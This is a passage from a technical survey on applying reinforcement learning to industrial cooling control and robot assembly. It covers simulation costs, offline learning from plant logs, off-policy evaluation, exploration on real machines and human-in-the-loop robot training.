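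Simulation takes 20 times as long as real practice for one part. If every part needs its own model, the ratio stays the same, so 100 parts take 4,000 hours in simulation and 200 hours in real practice. These figures illustrate the 2019 argument.

The result changes if the 40 hours of modelling produce a method that covers a whole family of parts. For 100 parts, that is 0.4 hours per part, and simulation saves time once there are more than 20 parts. But a new part usually needs some work of its own. If preparing its model takes p hours and the policy still needs r hours of real practice, then N parts take 40 + N(p + r) hours. Simulation saves time when p + r is less than 2 − 40/N, which is 1.6 hours for 100 parts.

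| Approach (illustrative hours) | 1 part | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on the real robot only | 2 | 200 |
| A separate model for each part | 40 | 4,000 |
| A shared method, with no work per part | 40 | 40 |
| A shared method, with 1 hour of preparation and half an hour of real practice per part | 41.5 | 190 |

With the half-hour of practice that Guo and colleagues used, an engineer would have about an hour to find, repair and check each CAD model before simulation lost its advantage. A shared method could also take far more than 40 hours to develop. If it took 400 hours, it would break even only after 200 parts, even if the individual parts needed no work.

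The calculation assumes that both approaches produce equally good policies. It leaves out computing time, the risk of damage during real practice, and the option to start training in simulation before the parts exist.

### Building the models automatically

One reply to the 2019 argument is that software can reduce the work per part to almost nothing, as it already has for some families of parts. Bronars and colleagues wrote a program that turns the outline of a hole and a chosen clearance into a peg and hole ready for simulation. It also generates gears, nuts and bolts. They trained in 12,288 simulated worlds at once, each of which could contain a different assembly.

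*MatchMaker* (2025) describes a system for less regular shapes. Given one part, it uses a vision-language model and geometric analysis to find the surfaces that should touch another part. A generative model then designs a mating part to fit them, and a final step erodes the surfaces to produce the chosen clearance. This creates more training examples with little effort. It is less useful for modelling a particular real connector, because the connector's counterpart already exists. If the user supplies both parts, the system only adjusts the clearance.

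Even so, Hansen and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that preparing parts for simulation "remains a tedious, human labor-intensive task", so they limited themselves to AutoMate's 100 assemblies. The generator from Bronars and colleagues came out a month later, but its pegs have the same cross-section along their whole length, unlike many of AutoMate's parts.

Modeling a part's dimensions accurately is harder to automate than modeling its general shape. A CAD file gives the intended dimensions, but the delivered part may differ from them by a large fraction of a 0.1 mm clearance. Scanning the part would capture its actual shape, but Hansen and colleagues note that ordinary depth cameras are noisy and blur the edges of small parts. Their scans are therefore unlikely to measure the clearance accurately enough.

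AI agents can also write the code for simulated tasks. In *SimScale* (2026), they write scripts for handling objects of new shapes, and the system keeps only the attempts that succeed in simulation. It produces thousands of training examples from one human demonstration, and policies trained on them worked on real objects not in the training data. *SimFoundry* (2026) generates whole scenes, along with variations on their objects and layouts. Policies trained in these scenes also worked on real robots without further training, and they handled unfamiliar objects better when the simulated objects were more varied.

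Both systems were developed for general handling tasks, such as throwing away rubbish or storing a marker pen, where an error of half a millimetre rarely matters. They are good evidence that software can produce variety with little effort, but neither was used to test whether software can also reproduce the contacts in a tight fit.

### Policies for parts that nobody modelled

The other reply is that a new part may not need a model if the policy has trained on enough similar ones. IndustReal showed an early sign of this when its policy for pegs also inserted two kinds of electrical plug that it had never trained on, in 17 of 20 real attempts.

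Bronars and colleagues tested the idea with a policy whose only input is how the robot's joints are moving. It has no camera or force sensor, and it isn't given the position of the hole or the shape of the peg. In simulation, it learned to press the peg against the surface and slide it until it caught the rim. It then ran on a real robot with no further training and succeeded in 173 of 237 insertion attempts (73%) across eight kinds of peg.

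Five of the pegs were within the range of its training, and it succeeded with each in 73 to 80% of attempts. The other three had a tighter clearance, a larger cross-section or a taller handle than any in training, and its success rate fell only slightly, to 66%, 66% and 72%. But two things made the task easier. The gap on each side was 0.5 to 1.5 mm, so even the tightest peg had as much room as AutoMate's parts had in simulation, and each attempt began with the peg already touching the surface near the hole.

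Hansen and colleagues used more complicated shapes. They trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and the robot planned its movements from those predictions. The robot succeeded about as often on ten new assemblies as on the 90 used in training. By comparison, AutoMate's shared policy for 80 assemblies succeeded in only 15.6% of attempts.

Sharing one model saved much computing time but made the robot less reliable. Training a separate model for one assembly took 40 hours on a consumer graphics card, so training 90 of them would take 150 days, compared with three days for the shared model. The separate models had an average success rate of 80%, compared with 55% for the shared one. Hansen and colleagues expect the shared model's rate to level off near 55% even with more training assemblies of the same kind. They tested it only in simulation,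 and the ten assemblies it had not trained on came from the same collection as the rest. The robot also received the approximate position of the socket and the point where the plug should end up.

The two studies differ on whether a camera helps a policy handle unfamiliar parts. Hansen and colleagues found that removing the camera sharply reduced success, but in simulated tests by Bronars and colleagues, policies with a camera did worse on unfamiliar shapes than policies without one. The difference may come from the kinds of parts used. A straight peg goes in the same way whatever its outline, so one method of searching by touch works for all straight pegs. Many of AutoMate's parts are asymmetrical and need different movements, and the robot can choose the right movement more easily if it can see the part. If so, a policy's success with a new part depends more on whether the part needs a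 movement similar to those it has practised than on how many parts it has practised with.

Researchers can also pick a policy for a similar part and retrain it. *SRSA* (2025) does this with a library of 90 policies. On ten new assemblies, the retrained policies had an average success rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.4% for policies trained from scratch. This saves some of the training, but each new part still needs a simulation to train in.

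Guo and colleagues avoided even that for three parts from the NIST board. For each one, they took a policy trained in simulation on a roughly similar AutoMate assembly and ran it on the real robot, where it succeeded in 40 to 70% of attempts. They then trained the camera-based corrections on the real part. A rectangular peg went in on all 20 test attempts, although the original policy had only handled a round one. A 4 mm round peg went in on only 80% of attempts, because its tiny hole in the shiny white board was barely visible to the cameras.

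The third part was a small gear with a clearance of 0.005 to 0.014 mm, compared with 0.5 to 1 mm for the part its policy was trained on. The corrected policy could still fit the gear. So a simulator may not need to reproduce the final clearance, as long as the policy trained in it succeeds often enough for the robot to learn from real attempts. Guo and colleagues warn that their corrections can't help when the simulated policy almost never works on the real part.

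## Learning from the records of an existing controller

Guo and colleagues' robot could practise on each real part for half an hour. The operator of a cooling plant may not allow any practice. But a plant that has run for years usually has records of what its controller did and what happened next. In offline RL, a program learns a policy from such records alone.

### What the logs contain and what they lack

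Each log entry gives the state of the plant, the action, the reward and the next state. Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on a working datacenter's logs, which covered 20 months for one server room and 15 months for another. At one entry every five minutes, that came to about 180,000 and 140,000 entries, each with more than 100 values. Researchers often test offline RL on much simpler tasks with a million entries.

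The lack of variety was a bigger problem than the number of entries. Each cooling unit had a PID controller, a standard industrial device that sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Operators rarely changed the temperature targets, and some fans ran at almost the same speed for long periods. The better such a controller works, the steadier the room stays and the less its records vary. Researchers call the share of possible situations and actions that a dataset contains its *coverage*. If a fan has run at 60% speed for 20 months, the logs contain almost nothing about 50%, and another 20 months at 60% would not help.

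Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that violations of safety limits are likely to be very rare in logs, and that operators often take the limits for granted and don't write them down. A program trained on such logs has few, if any, examples of what happens beyond the limits.

Because the old controller reacts to the state, cause and effect can also be hard to separate in the logs. Fans speed up when a room is getting hot, so high speeds and high temperatures occur together. A model fitted to the logs can then get the fans' effect wrong or ignore the actions. The simulated valves in the hotel project had this fault. In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) list this problem among those they met in years of applying offline RL, along with delays, outside disturbances and very small datasets.

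### How ordinary RL fails on old data

Many RL algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They adjust Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To find that action, they have to compare the estimates for all actions, including those that never occur in the logs.

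Suppose a plant always stays in the same state and earns a reward of 1 per step, whatever the fan speed. With γ = 0.9, the true value of every action is 10. The logs contain only a fan speed of 60%. Suppose the neural network that computes Q also outputs a value for 50%, and that this value is always 1 higher than its value for 60%.

1. The algorithm looks for the best next action and picks 50%, because of the extra point.
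2. It uses that value to update the recorded action, so Q(60%) rises from 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9.
3. The network's number for 50% rises too, to 11.9, and the next update raises Q(60%) to 11.7.
4. The estimates stop rising when Q(60%) reaches 19 and Q(50%) reaches 20, about twice their true value.

A longer look-ahead makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, and the same one-point error raises Q(60%) to 199. If the network's estimate for 50% is too high by 5% rather than by one point, each update multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, so it grows without limit.

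The network's guesses about unrecorded actions can be too high or too low, but picking the action with the highest guess favors overestimates, as training in a simulator does. In ordinary RL, the program would soon try 50%, find that it earns no more reward than 60% does, and correct the estimate. An offline program can't make this correction because it learns only from the records.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it with DDPG, a standard RL algorithm, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned side by side from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm received a million steps recorded from a well-trained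 policy. It soon chose actions that the policy would not have taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn. Even a dataset with a lot of random variation in the actions led to unstable value estimates and poor performance.

A year later, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same on Atari games. When all the data came from a single policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy.

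Even a program that only copies the old controller can drift. One small mistake can take the plant to a state that is not in the logs, where the program is more likely to make another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a widely used tutorial, shows that if a copied policy is wrong in a fraction ε of the recorded states, the number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε in the worst case. With ε = 0.001 and a day of 288 five-minute decisions, that is about 83 mistakes. If somebody could also supply the right actions for the states that the new policy reaches, the number would grow only as Hε, or about 0.3.

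### Four kinds of remedy

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second network to generate only actions like those logged in similar states, then picked the one with the highest Q value. They proved that, in a system with no randomness and finitely many states, a simple version of this method does at least as well as the old controller from any recorded state. A later method, TD3+BC, gets a similar effect by adding one term to the policy's objective. For each recorded state s and action a, it trains the policy π to maximise λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)². The second term penalises distance from the recorded action, and λ sets the weight of the estimated value relative to that penalty. But if the old controller was poor, every policy close to it may be poor too.

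Another approach is to lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty during training that lowers Q for actions outside the data. Other methods train several Q networks and use the lowest estimate, because the networks tend to disagree where they have no data. MOPO applies the same idea when training a policy in a simulator learned from the logs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward where the simulator is likely to be wrong.

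A method can also avoid evaluating unrecorded actions at all. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how good a state is from the logged actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. In the fan example, Q(60%) would stay at 10. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) examines HOFLON, a method for process plants that fits its estimates to the rewards that followed each recorded action. Because HOFLON never fits one estimate to another, errors can't build up in a loop. It still has to choose actions when it runs the plant, and the paper tests a version that also takes the uncertainty of each estimate into account.

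All of these methods depend on variety in the logs. If the old controller nearly always did the same thing in the same situation, then staying close to its actions, or learning only from them, amounts to copying it. Zhan and colleagues argue that, for this reason, existing methods are too conservative for most real plants. They built in physical knowledge, which also applies to actions missing from the logs.

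### Judging a new policy from old data

Before a new policy runs the plant, the operator will want to know whether it is better than the old one. Estimating this from existing logs is called *off-policy evaluation*. The most direct method is reweighting, which gives more weight to runs in which the old controller acted as the new policy would have.

If β(a | s) is the probability that the old controller takes action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the same probability for the new policy, then each logged run gets the weight

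w = π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/β(a₂ | s₂) × …,

with one factor for every step. The estimate is the average over all runs of w times the run's total reward. On average, this gives the right answer.

This estimate is unreliable for long runs because the weight is a product over all the steps. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the old controller took that action half the time. Each matching step doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero. About one in a million 20-step runs matches at every step, and its weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. With 10,000 logged runs, there is a 99% chance that none match and the estimate is zero. If one does match, the estimate is about 105 times that run's reward. At one step every five minutes, a run lasts 100 minutes, so an operator would need about 200 years of logs to expect a single match.

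If the old controller never took the new policy's action, β is zero and the weight is undefined, so no amount of such data can show how good the new policy is. This is the normal case in industry, because a PID controller always responds to the same readings and history in the same way.

Researchers have improved the method in several ways. A reward can't depend on later actions, so it can be weighted using only the factors up to its own step. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. *Doubly robust* estimators combine the weights with a learned model, and are correct on average if either the model or the old controller's probabilities are right. Other methods compare how often each policy visits a state, which avoids the long product. But as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains, all of these methods still fail when the new policy differs too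 much from the old one.

An engineer can also test the policy in a model learned from the logs. But that model is itself a simulator, and it is least reliable for the actions the old controller avoided. Gao and colleagues found no evaluation method stable enough for their benchmark. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) says that the process industries have hardly explored such methods, even though they have plenty of old data and trying untested controllers is expensive.

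### A datacenter controller trained on logs

Zhan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a policy can learn from narrow logs and still improve on the old controller. They worked in two rooms of a large commercial datacenter in China that hosts a video-sharing website. Each room has ten or eleven cooling units. The state has about 80 variables, including temperatures, humidity and server power. Every five minutes, the policy sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, for a total of 22 values in a room with eleven units.

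The reward falls with the cube of each fan speed, which tracks fan power, and with each valve opening. It also includes a penalty for warm air in the cold aisles, ln(1 + e^(T − L)), where T is a sensor's temperature and L is the limit. This penalty is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit and 0.69 at the limit, then rises by about one for each further degree. A similar term penalizes the units for blowing out air that is too warm.

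Zhan and colleagues built physical knowledge into the model in two ways. The first is the structure of the network, a graph in which each sensor and cooling unit is a node. Links connect neighbouring sensors to each other and each sensor to the cooling units near it. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from limited data that a fan mainly affects the aisle beside it.

The second is a constraint based on time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of motion have the same form whether time runs forwards or backwards. The network compresses the state and action into shorter codes, z and u. A forward model f(z, u) predicts how z will change over the next step, and a reverse model g starts from the next state and predicts the change back. Training penalises the size of f(z, u) + g(z + f(z, u), u), which is zero when a step forwards followed by a step backwards returns to the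 starting point. The constraint is better understood as a check that the two learned models describe the same process than as a law of cooling, since heat doesn't flow from cold air to hot air by itself.

The policy then learns much as in TD3+BC, by maximising estimated value while staying close to recorded actions, but with a further penalty on actions for which the forward and reverse models disagree. The program can compute this penalty even for actions that never occur in the logs. This gives it some information about which unrecorded actions to avoid, although the two models can agree and both be wrong.

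Zhan and colleagues chose the best trained policies by evaluating them offline and inspecting the actions they proposed. They then ran these policies in the datacenter for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024. The operator let the policies control four cooling units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of the units. The table gives the cooling units' electricity use as a percentage of the servers' electricity use.

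| Controller and period | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Old controllers, 5 and 6 May | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
| New policy on some units, 7 to 9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| New policy on all units, October or November | 3.40% | 4.85% |

Across all reported runs, the saving was 14 to 21%, and no cold aisle exceeded its limit of 25°C. The policy mostly ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider.

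The percentages cover only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers, pumps and towers that supply the cold water. The largest savings equal about 1% of the servers' electricity. Opening the valves wider could have shifted some of the electricity use to the water system. To check, Zhan and colleagues compared the periods just before and after their policy took over all the units, and found no noticeable change in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. They do not report the chillers' power.

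The choice of baseline also needs care. Zhan and colleagues picked periods of 5.5 to 7.5 hours when the old controllers had faced a similar server load, rather than alternating days as Luo and colleagues did. The runs with all units took place in autumn, but the baseline for their percentages was a day in May. Two other tests make it unlikely that the season or the choice of days explains the whole saving. Cooling energy fell clearly when the policy took over in autumn, with the server load steady. In Room B, the policy ran four units for two weeks in June, and the old controllers ran them for the next two. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

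The safety record is good but short. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would be compatible with a true rate of about one every four weeks. During many of those hours, the old controllers still ran most of the units in the room and could have made up for a mistake. The two runs in the table that used all units lasted 24 and 55 hours.

The policy may have improved on the old controllers, despite the lack of variety in their logs, partly because its settings didn't have to differ much from theirs. As with Meta's fans, a small cut in speed saves a larger share of energy. If fans use nearly all of the units' energy, a 5 to 8% cut in speed saves 14 to 21% of that energy. The old controllers also worked separately, each responding to its own sensor, and often overshot their targets. A policy that uses readings from the whole room can save energy by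 coordinating the units, without using any extreme setting.

### What the small testbed added

The datacenter's operator would not have allowed riskier methods on working servers, so Zhan and colleagues built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder, and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. The baselines included the unit's own PID controller, a planning method from Google, and the offline methods CQL and IQL.

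Zhan and colleagues' method used the least energy for the cooling it provided at all three loads and never exceeded the limit. CQL and an older method, CCA, also saved energy but controlled temperature poorly. CCA's result fits the earlier theory well, because CCA is based on DDPG, the algorithm that had failed on Fujimoto and colleagues' fixed datasets. CCA's designers meant it to be trained in a simulator, but Zhan and colleagues trained it on the logs instead.

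On the testbed, the policy saved much less energy without the time-reversal constraint, at both low and high load. In a separate test on the logs from Room B, removing either the constraint or the graph made the model's predictions worse.

However, the testbed was an easier problem than the datacenter, because the policy set one temperature target instead of 22 values and the 61 days of logs covered a wider range of settings. The comparison shows that the method beats its competitors when the logs have fairly good coverage. Nobody has compared the methods on the narrow logs for which Zhan and colleagues designed theirs.

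### A benchmark with realistic logs

Gao and colleagues built NeoRL-2 to test offline RL on data with the faults of industrial logs. They could not use real plant data, partly for privacy and partly because nobody could test the resulting policies. Instead, they simulated seven tasks and, for each one, recorded logs from a single mediocre, deterministic controller. Most tasks have about 100,000 entries, but the nuclear fusion task has only 2,000 because real fusion experiments are expensive.

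They tested nine methods. The table shows four of them, with scores from the *Dataset Card for NeoRL-2* by Polixir, the company behind the benchmark. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to a good policy trained by ordinary RL in the simulator.

| Task | Old controller | Plain copying | TD3+BC | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow in a long pipe | 69 | 69 | 82 | 81 | −26 |
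| Blood glucose | 74 | 75 | 74 | 11 | 35 |
| Rocket landing in wind | 75 | 73 | 80 | 74 | −28 |
| Hopping robot, varying friction | 29 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Two masses on springs | 57 | 65 | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Nuclear fusion | 49 | 55 | 55 | 56 | −12 |
| Running robot with safety limits | 74 | 70 | 69 | 71 | 24 |

Gao and colleagues would consider a task solved at a score of 95, which no method reached on any task. No method beat the old controller by five points on more than half the tasks. TD3+BC, the most reliable method, beat the old controller on six tasks, but by more than five points on only two. Methods that train in a simulator learned from the logs, such as MOPO, were the least stable. All nine methods did worse than the old controller on the running robot, where the logs contain no unsafe behaviour and breaking a limit ends the run with a large penalty.

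Some of the gains are not due to RL. Plain copying is not designed to improve on the old controller, yet it scored eight points higher than that controller on the springs and six points higher on fusion. TD3+BC and CQL did hardly any better than copying on the fusion task.

Results on real systems may be worse than these scores suggest, because Gao and colleagues chose each method's settings by testing the resulting policies in the simulator. A plant operator with only logs would have to choose the settings by off-policy evaluation. But the benchmark's simulators are deliberately simple, and its general-purpose methods use no physical knowledge of the tasks, whereas the datacenter controller did. Methods have also improved since, and *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports one with the best score on four of the seven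 tasks and a total well above TD3+BC's.

### How far logs alone can go

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues concluded that, without a simulator, all exploring has to happen on the real system. The datacenter trial shows that a first improvement may not need any exploring. But the improvement has to be fairly close to what the old controller did, and the weather and load have to vary enough for the program to find it. If nobody has ever used the best combination of settings for a plant, the logs contain no direct evidence of it, and only physical knowledge could suggest it.

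A system can learn more from logs of experiments than from logs of routine operation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 attempts logged during earlier experiments, including many failures. Further practice on the real robot still improved its grasping considerably.

Engineers therefore often start with logs. The survey of process industries describes a controller for an industrial distillation column that learned first from the plant's historical records and then from running the column. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had proposed the same kind of loop, in which each new policy produces the data for training the next. They wrote that the first policy matters most, because owners usually demand a minimum level of performance before they give a program access to their system.

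Running the new policy also tests it in a way the logs can't. But if the policy always responds to the same situation in the same way, its logs will soon be as narrow as the old ones. Someone then has to vary the settings on purpose, and a few hours of that may be more useful than many more months of routine records.

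## Exploring on the real machine with a small budget of trials

How much an operator can vary on purpose depends on how many trials the machine allows. A cooling plant with a new decision every five minutes goes through 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year. A single plant running in real time can't provide more data than that in a year, and a year includes only one summer.

A plant needs time to settle after a change, so the number of useful experiments is much smaller than the number of steps. If an operator allows experiments 5% of the time and each one takes an hour, there is time for 438 a year. Trying every combination of twelve settings at just three levels each would take 531,441 experiments, or more than 1,200 years.

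Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that a real system has no separate training environment. The policy has to run the plant acceptably while it learns, so every exploratory action has real consequences. They suggest comparing learning methods by how little data each needs to reach a required level of performance.

A robot arm may make 50 decisions a second and finish an attempt in ten seconds, but then someone has to put the parts back and judge whether the attempt succeeded. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), it took about 40 minutes to collect five minutes of data on the critical part of one task. Robots also wear out, and they usually need a person nearby to stop them. Feedback is sparser than in a plant, where meters report energy use at every step. Most robot tasks produce a single result, success or failure, after hundreds or thousands of steps.

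### Three hours of random settings in a datacenter

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues at Google tested how much deliberate exploration is worth in a cooling system. The system served the server floor of a large datacenter and had dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve. The task was to keep the cold-aisle temperatures and the air pressure between aisles close to their targets while using as little fan power and water as possible. The existing PID controllers worked separately, so some air handlers could run at full capacity while others did very little.

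To explore, the program moved every fan and valve by a small random amount every 30 seconds:

u[t+1] = u[t] + v, cut off at u_min and u_max,

where u is the setting and v is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The researchers used past operation to choose a safe range for each setting. They kept Δ small because sudden large changes can wear out the hardware.

They then fitted a linear model to the results:

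x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1].

Here x contains the temperatures and pressures, u the fan and valve settings, and d the servers' power and the temperature of the incoming water, which the program can't control. The matrices A, B and C contain the numbers to be learned. The real system isn't linear, but a linear model can be a good approximation over a limited range.

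Three hours contain only 360 steps of 30 seconds, which would normally be far too few for a system with so many sensors. Lazic and colleagues made them enough by letting each temperature or pressure depend only on nearby equipment and by using the same coefficients for every similar location, which the floor's regular layout allowed. With 50 air handlers, for example, 360 steps would give 18,000 examples of how a fan affects the air near it, although neighbouring examples wouldn't be fully independent.

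To control the floor, the program used the model to plan the next several steps, searching for settings that kept the predicted temperatures and pressures near their targets at low cost. It carried out only the first step of the plan, then planned again 30 seconds later from new readings. Replanning limits the harm from an inaccurate model because new readings soon show when a prediction was wrong.

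The researchers compared three versions of this controller, which differed only in their training data. The first used the three hours of random exploration. The second used a week of the old controllers' logs, 56 times as much data. The third used three hours of data collected while the program chose whatever looked best according to its current model, refitting the model as it went, with no deliberate exploration.

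Each controller then ran the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in the researchers' own units, over the times when the temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Incoming water | Server load | Random exploration | Week of logs | No deliberate exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
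| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All conditions | | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The controller trained on logs cost 7% more to run than the one trained on random exploration, and the one trained without deliberate exploration cost 27% more. That last controller happened to receive warmer water, but this explains little of the difference. Under the same mix of conditions as the exploration-trained controller, its average cost would have been about 137 instead of 140.4.

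The advantage over the logs is less certain. Over all the data, including times when the floor was off target, the exploration-trained controller cost 115.9 on average and the log-trained one 116.6, which is practically the same. Leaving out the off-target readings is reasonable, because a controller can save energy by missing its targets. The log-trained controller was close to both targets in 77% of the readings, compared with 86% for the exploration-trained one. But each controller had one training run and about one day of testing, so a 7% difference could be partly luck.

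### Why random settings are so informative

A simple example shows why more logs may not help. Let x be how far a room is above its target temperature and u how far a fan is above its normal speed. Suppose the next value of x is 0.9x − 0.4u and the old controller always sets u equal to x. The next value of x is then always 0.5x.

An engineer who has only the logs can't recover the true rule. The rules 0.7x − 0.2u and 0.5x both fit the data perfectly, even though the fan has no effect in the second. Those two rules and the true one would fit another year of logs equally well. But if the engineer adds a random amount v to the fan speed, the next temperature becomes 0.5x − 0.4v. The engineer can then find the fan's true effect, 0.4, by comparing steps with different values of v.

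The datacenter's logs had a similar problem. The old controllers kept the air leaving each air handler a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature alone, without learning what the valve did.

A program that always picks the action that looks best can get stuck in the same way, because its settings also follow from its readings. Lazic and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that such a program can settle permanently on a wrong model. In their test, the program tried a wider range of settings than the logs contained but still produced the most expensive controller, perhaps because it had much less data.

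They also compared the exploration-trained controller with the old PID controllers, and estimated that it could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. Part of the saving came from controlling the cold aisles directly, which let the floor run slightly warmer. When the new controller used the old controllers' temperature targets, the saving was 6%. The old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the server load was low.

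Three hours of exploration is short compared with the weeks it usually takes to set up the cooling for a new server floor. But other plants may need much longer. At one step every five minutes, 360 steps take 30 hours, and a chiller plant doesn't have dozens of similar machines to learn from at once. The model may also become inaccurate when conditions change. The researchers kept updating it during operation, but they note that unusual conditions or gradual drift might require more exploration.

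### Learning a robot task in a few hours

Random settings work well for a fan because every setting has a measurable effect. But a robot arm that moves at random will almost never plug in a cable, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, HIL-SERL, that overcame this problem. It learned a range of difficult tasks on real robots, most of them in one to two and a half hours.

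The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations by a person, so it has examples of success before its first attempt. The researchers also train a separate network to recognise success from camera images, using about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which take around five minutes to collect. The network is usually more than 95% accurate, and its output serves as the reward, so nobody has to score each attempt.

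The program stores every attempt and trains on it repeatedly. Half of each batch of training data comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice. The program learns a Q function, as many offline methods do, but the robot's practice corrects estimates that are too high.

A person watches the robot and takes control with a handheld device when it gets stuck or is heading for trouble. The program saves these corrections along with the demonstrations. The person corrects the robot often at first and less as it improves, but avoids repeatedly completing the task for it, because the program would then overestimate how well its own policy does from the same position.

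The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning, which used the same amount of human data but no RL.

| Task | Hours of practice | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
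| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |

Over all the tasks, imitation succeeded in 49.7% of attempts and HIL-SERL in 100%. The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also 1.8 times as fast on average.

The last two tasks in the table are especially relevant to the 2019 argument because both involve objects that are hard to simulate. A timing belt changes shape as the arms handle it. A whip bends as it moves fast through the air, much like the flung cloth that simulators still predict poorly. The robot also has to hit the block hard enough to remove it without knocking over the tower. Training on the real robot required no model of any of this. The robot learned the whipping task from 30 demonstrations and 75 minutes of practice, with no corrections.

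The tasks were short, though, and in many the robot began with the part already in its gripper. The researchers also trained a separate policy for each task. To assemble a complete IKEA shelf, they joined three policies with pre-programmed movements and let each policy try twice. The robot built the shelf in all ten trials, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%.

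### Practising with a pretrained model

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly started from large pretrained vision-language-action models instead of training a new policy for each task. These models, such as the π0.5 model used for folding cloth, are often slow or unreliable, but practice on the real robot can improve them.

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) did this at the robotics company Physical Intelligence with a method called RECAP. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If it first predicts 100 more steps, and predicts 70 more after the robot has taken 20, the robot has gained ten steps on the prediction. The program labels an action good if this gain exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action, with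 the label as an extra input, and always receives the "good" label when it controls the robot.

This lets the program learn from failed attempts without copying them. It also works with different kinds of data, so the team could combine demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections. Success rose above 90% after one round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% after two. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, but about twice as many after the second. Each round of box assembly could take up to 160 hours of robot time, at up to ten minutes an attempt.

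On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight. People still had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and make some of the corrections. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore very little. They rely on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

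Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, used much less practice by training only a small network. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and used it for the easy parts of each task. For the critical part, such as lining up a screwdriver, the small network adjusted the large model's proposed movements. The training objective rewarded movements with a high estimated value and penalised movements far from the large model's proposals.

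Each task began with one to ten hours of demonstrations. The robot then made 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. Its success rate at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%, and it became about three times as fast at the critical part of some tasks. On an Ethernet plug, half of the robot's attempts at the critical part were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also learned to press and wiggle the plug if it didn't go in at once, which nobody had demonstrated.

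HIL-SERL failed to learn this Ethernet task with the same amount of data. It chooses one movement at a time, so hundreds of decisions separate an early movement from the final success or failure. The newer method chooses ten movements at once, so it makes a tenth as many decisions. Charles Xu and Sergey Levine worked on both projects, so unfamiliarity with HIL-SERL probably didn't distort the comparison.

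### Using more robots and less human help

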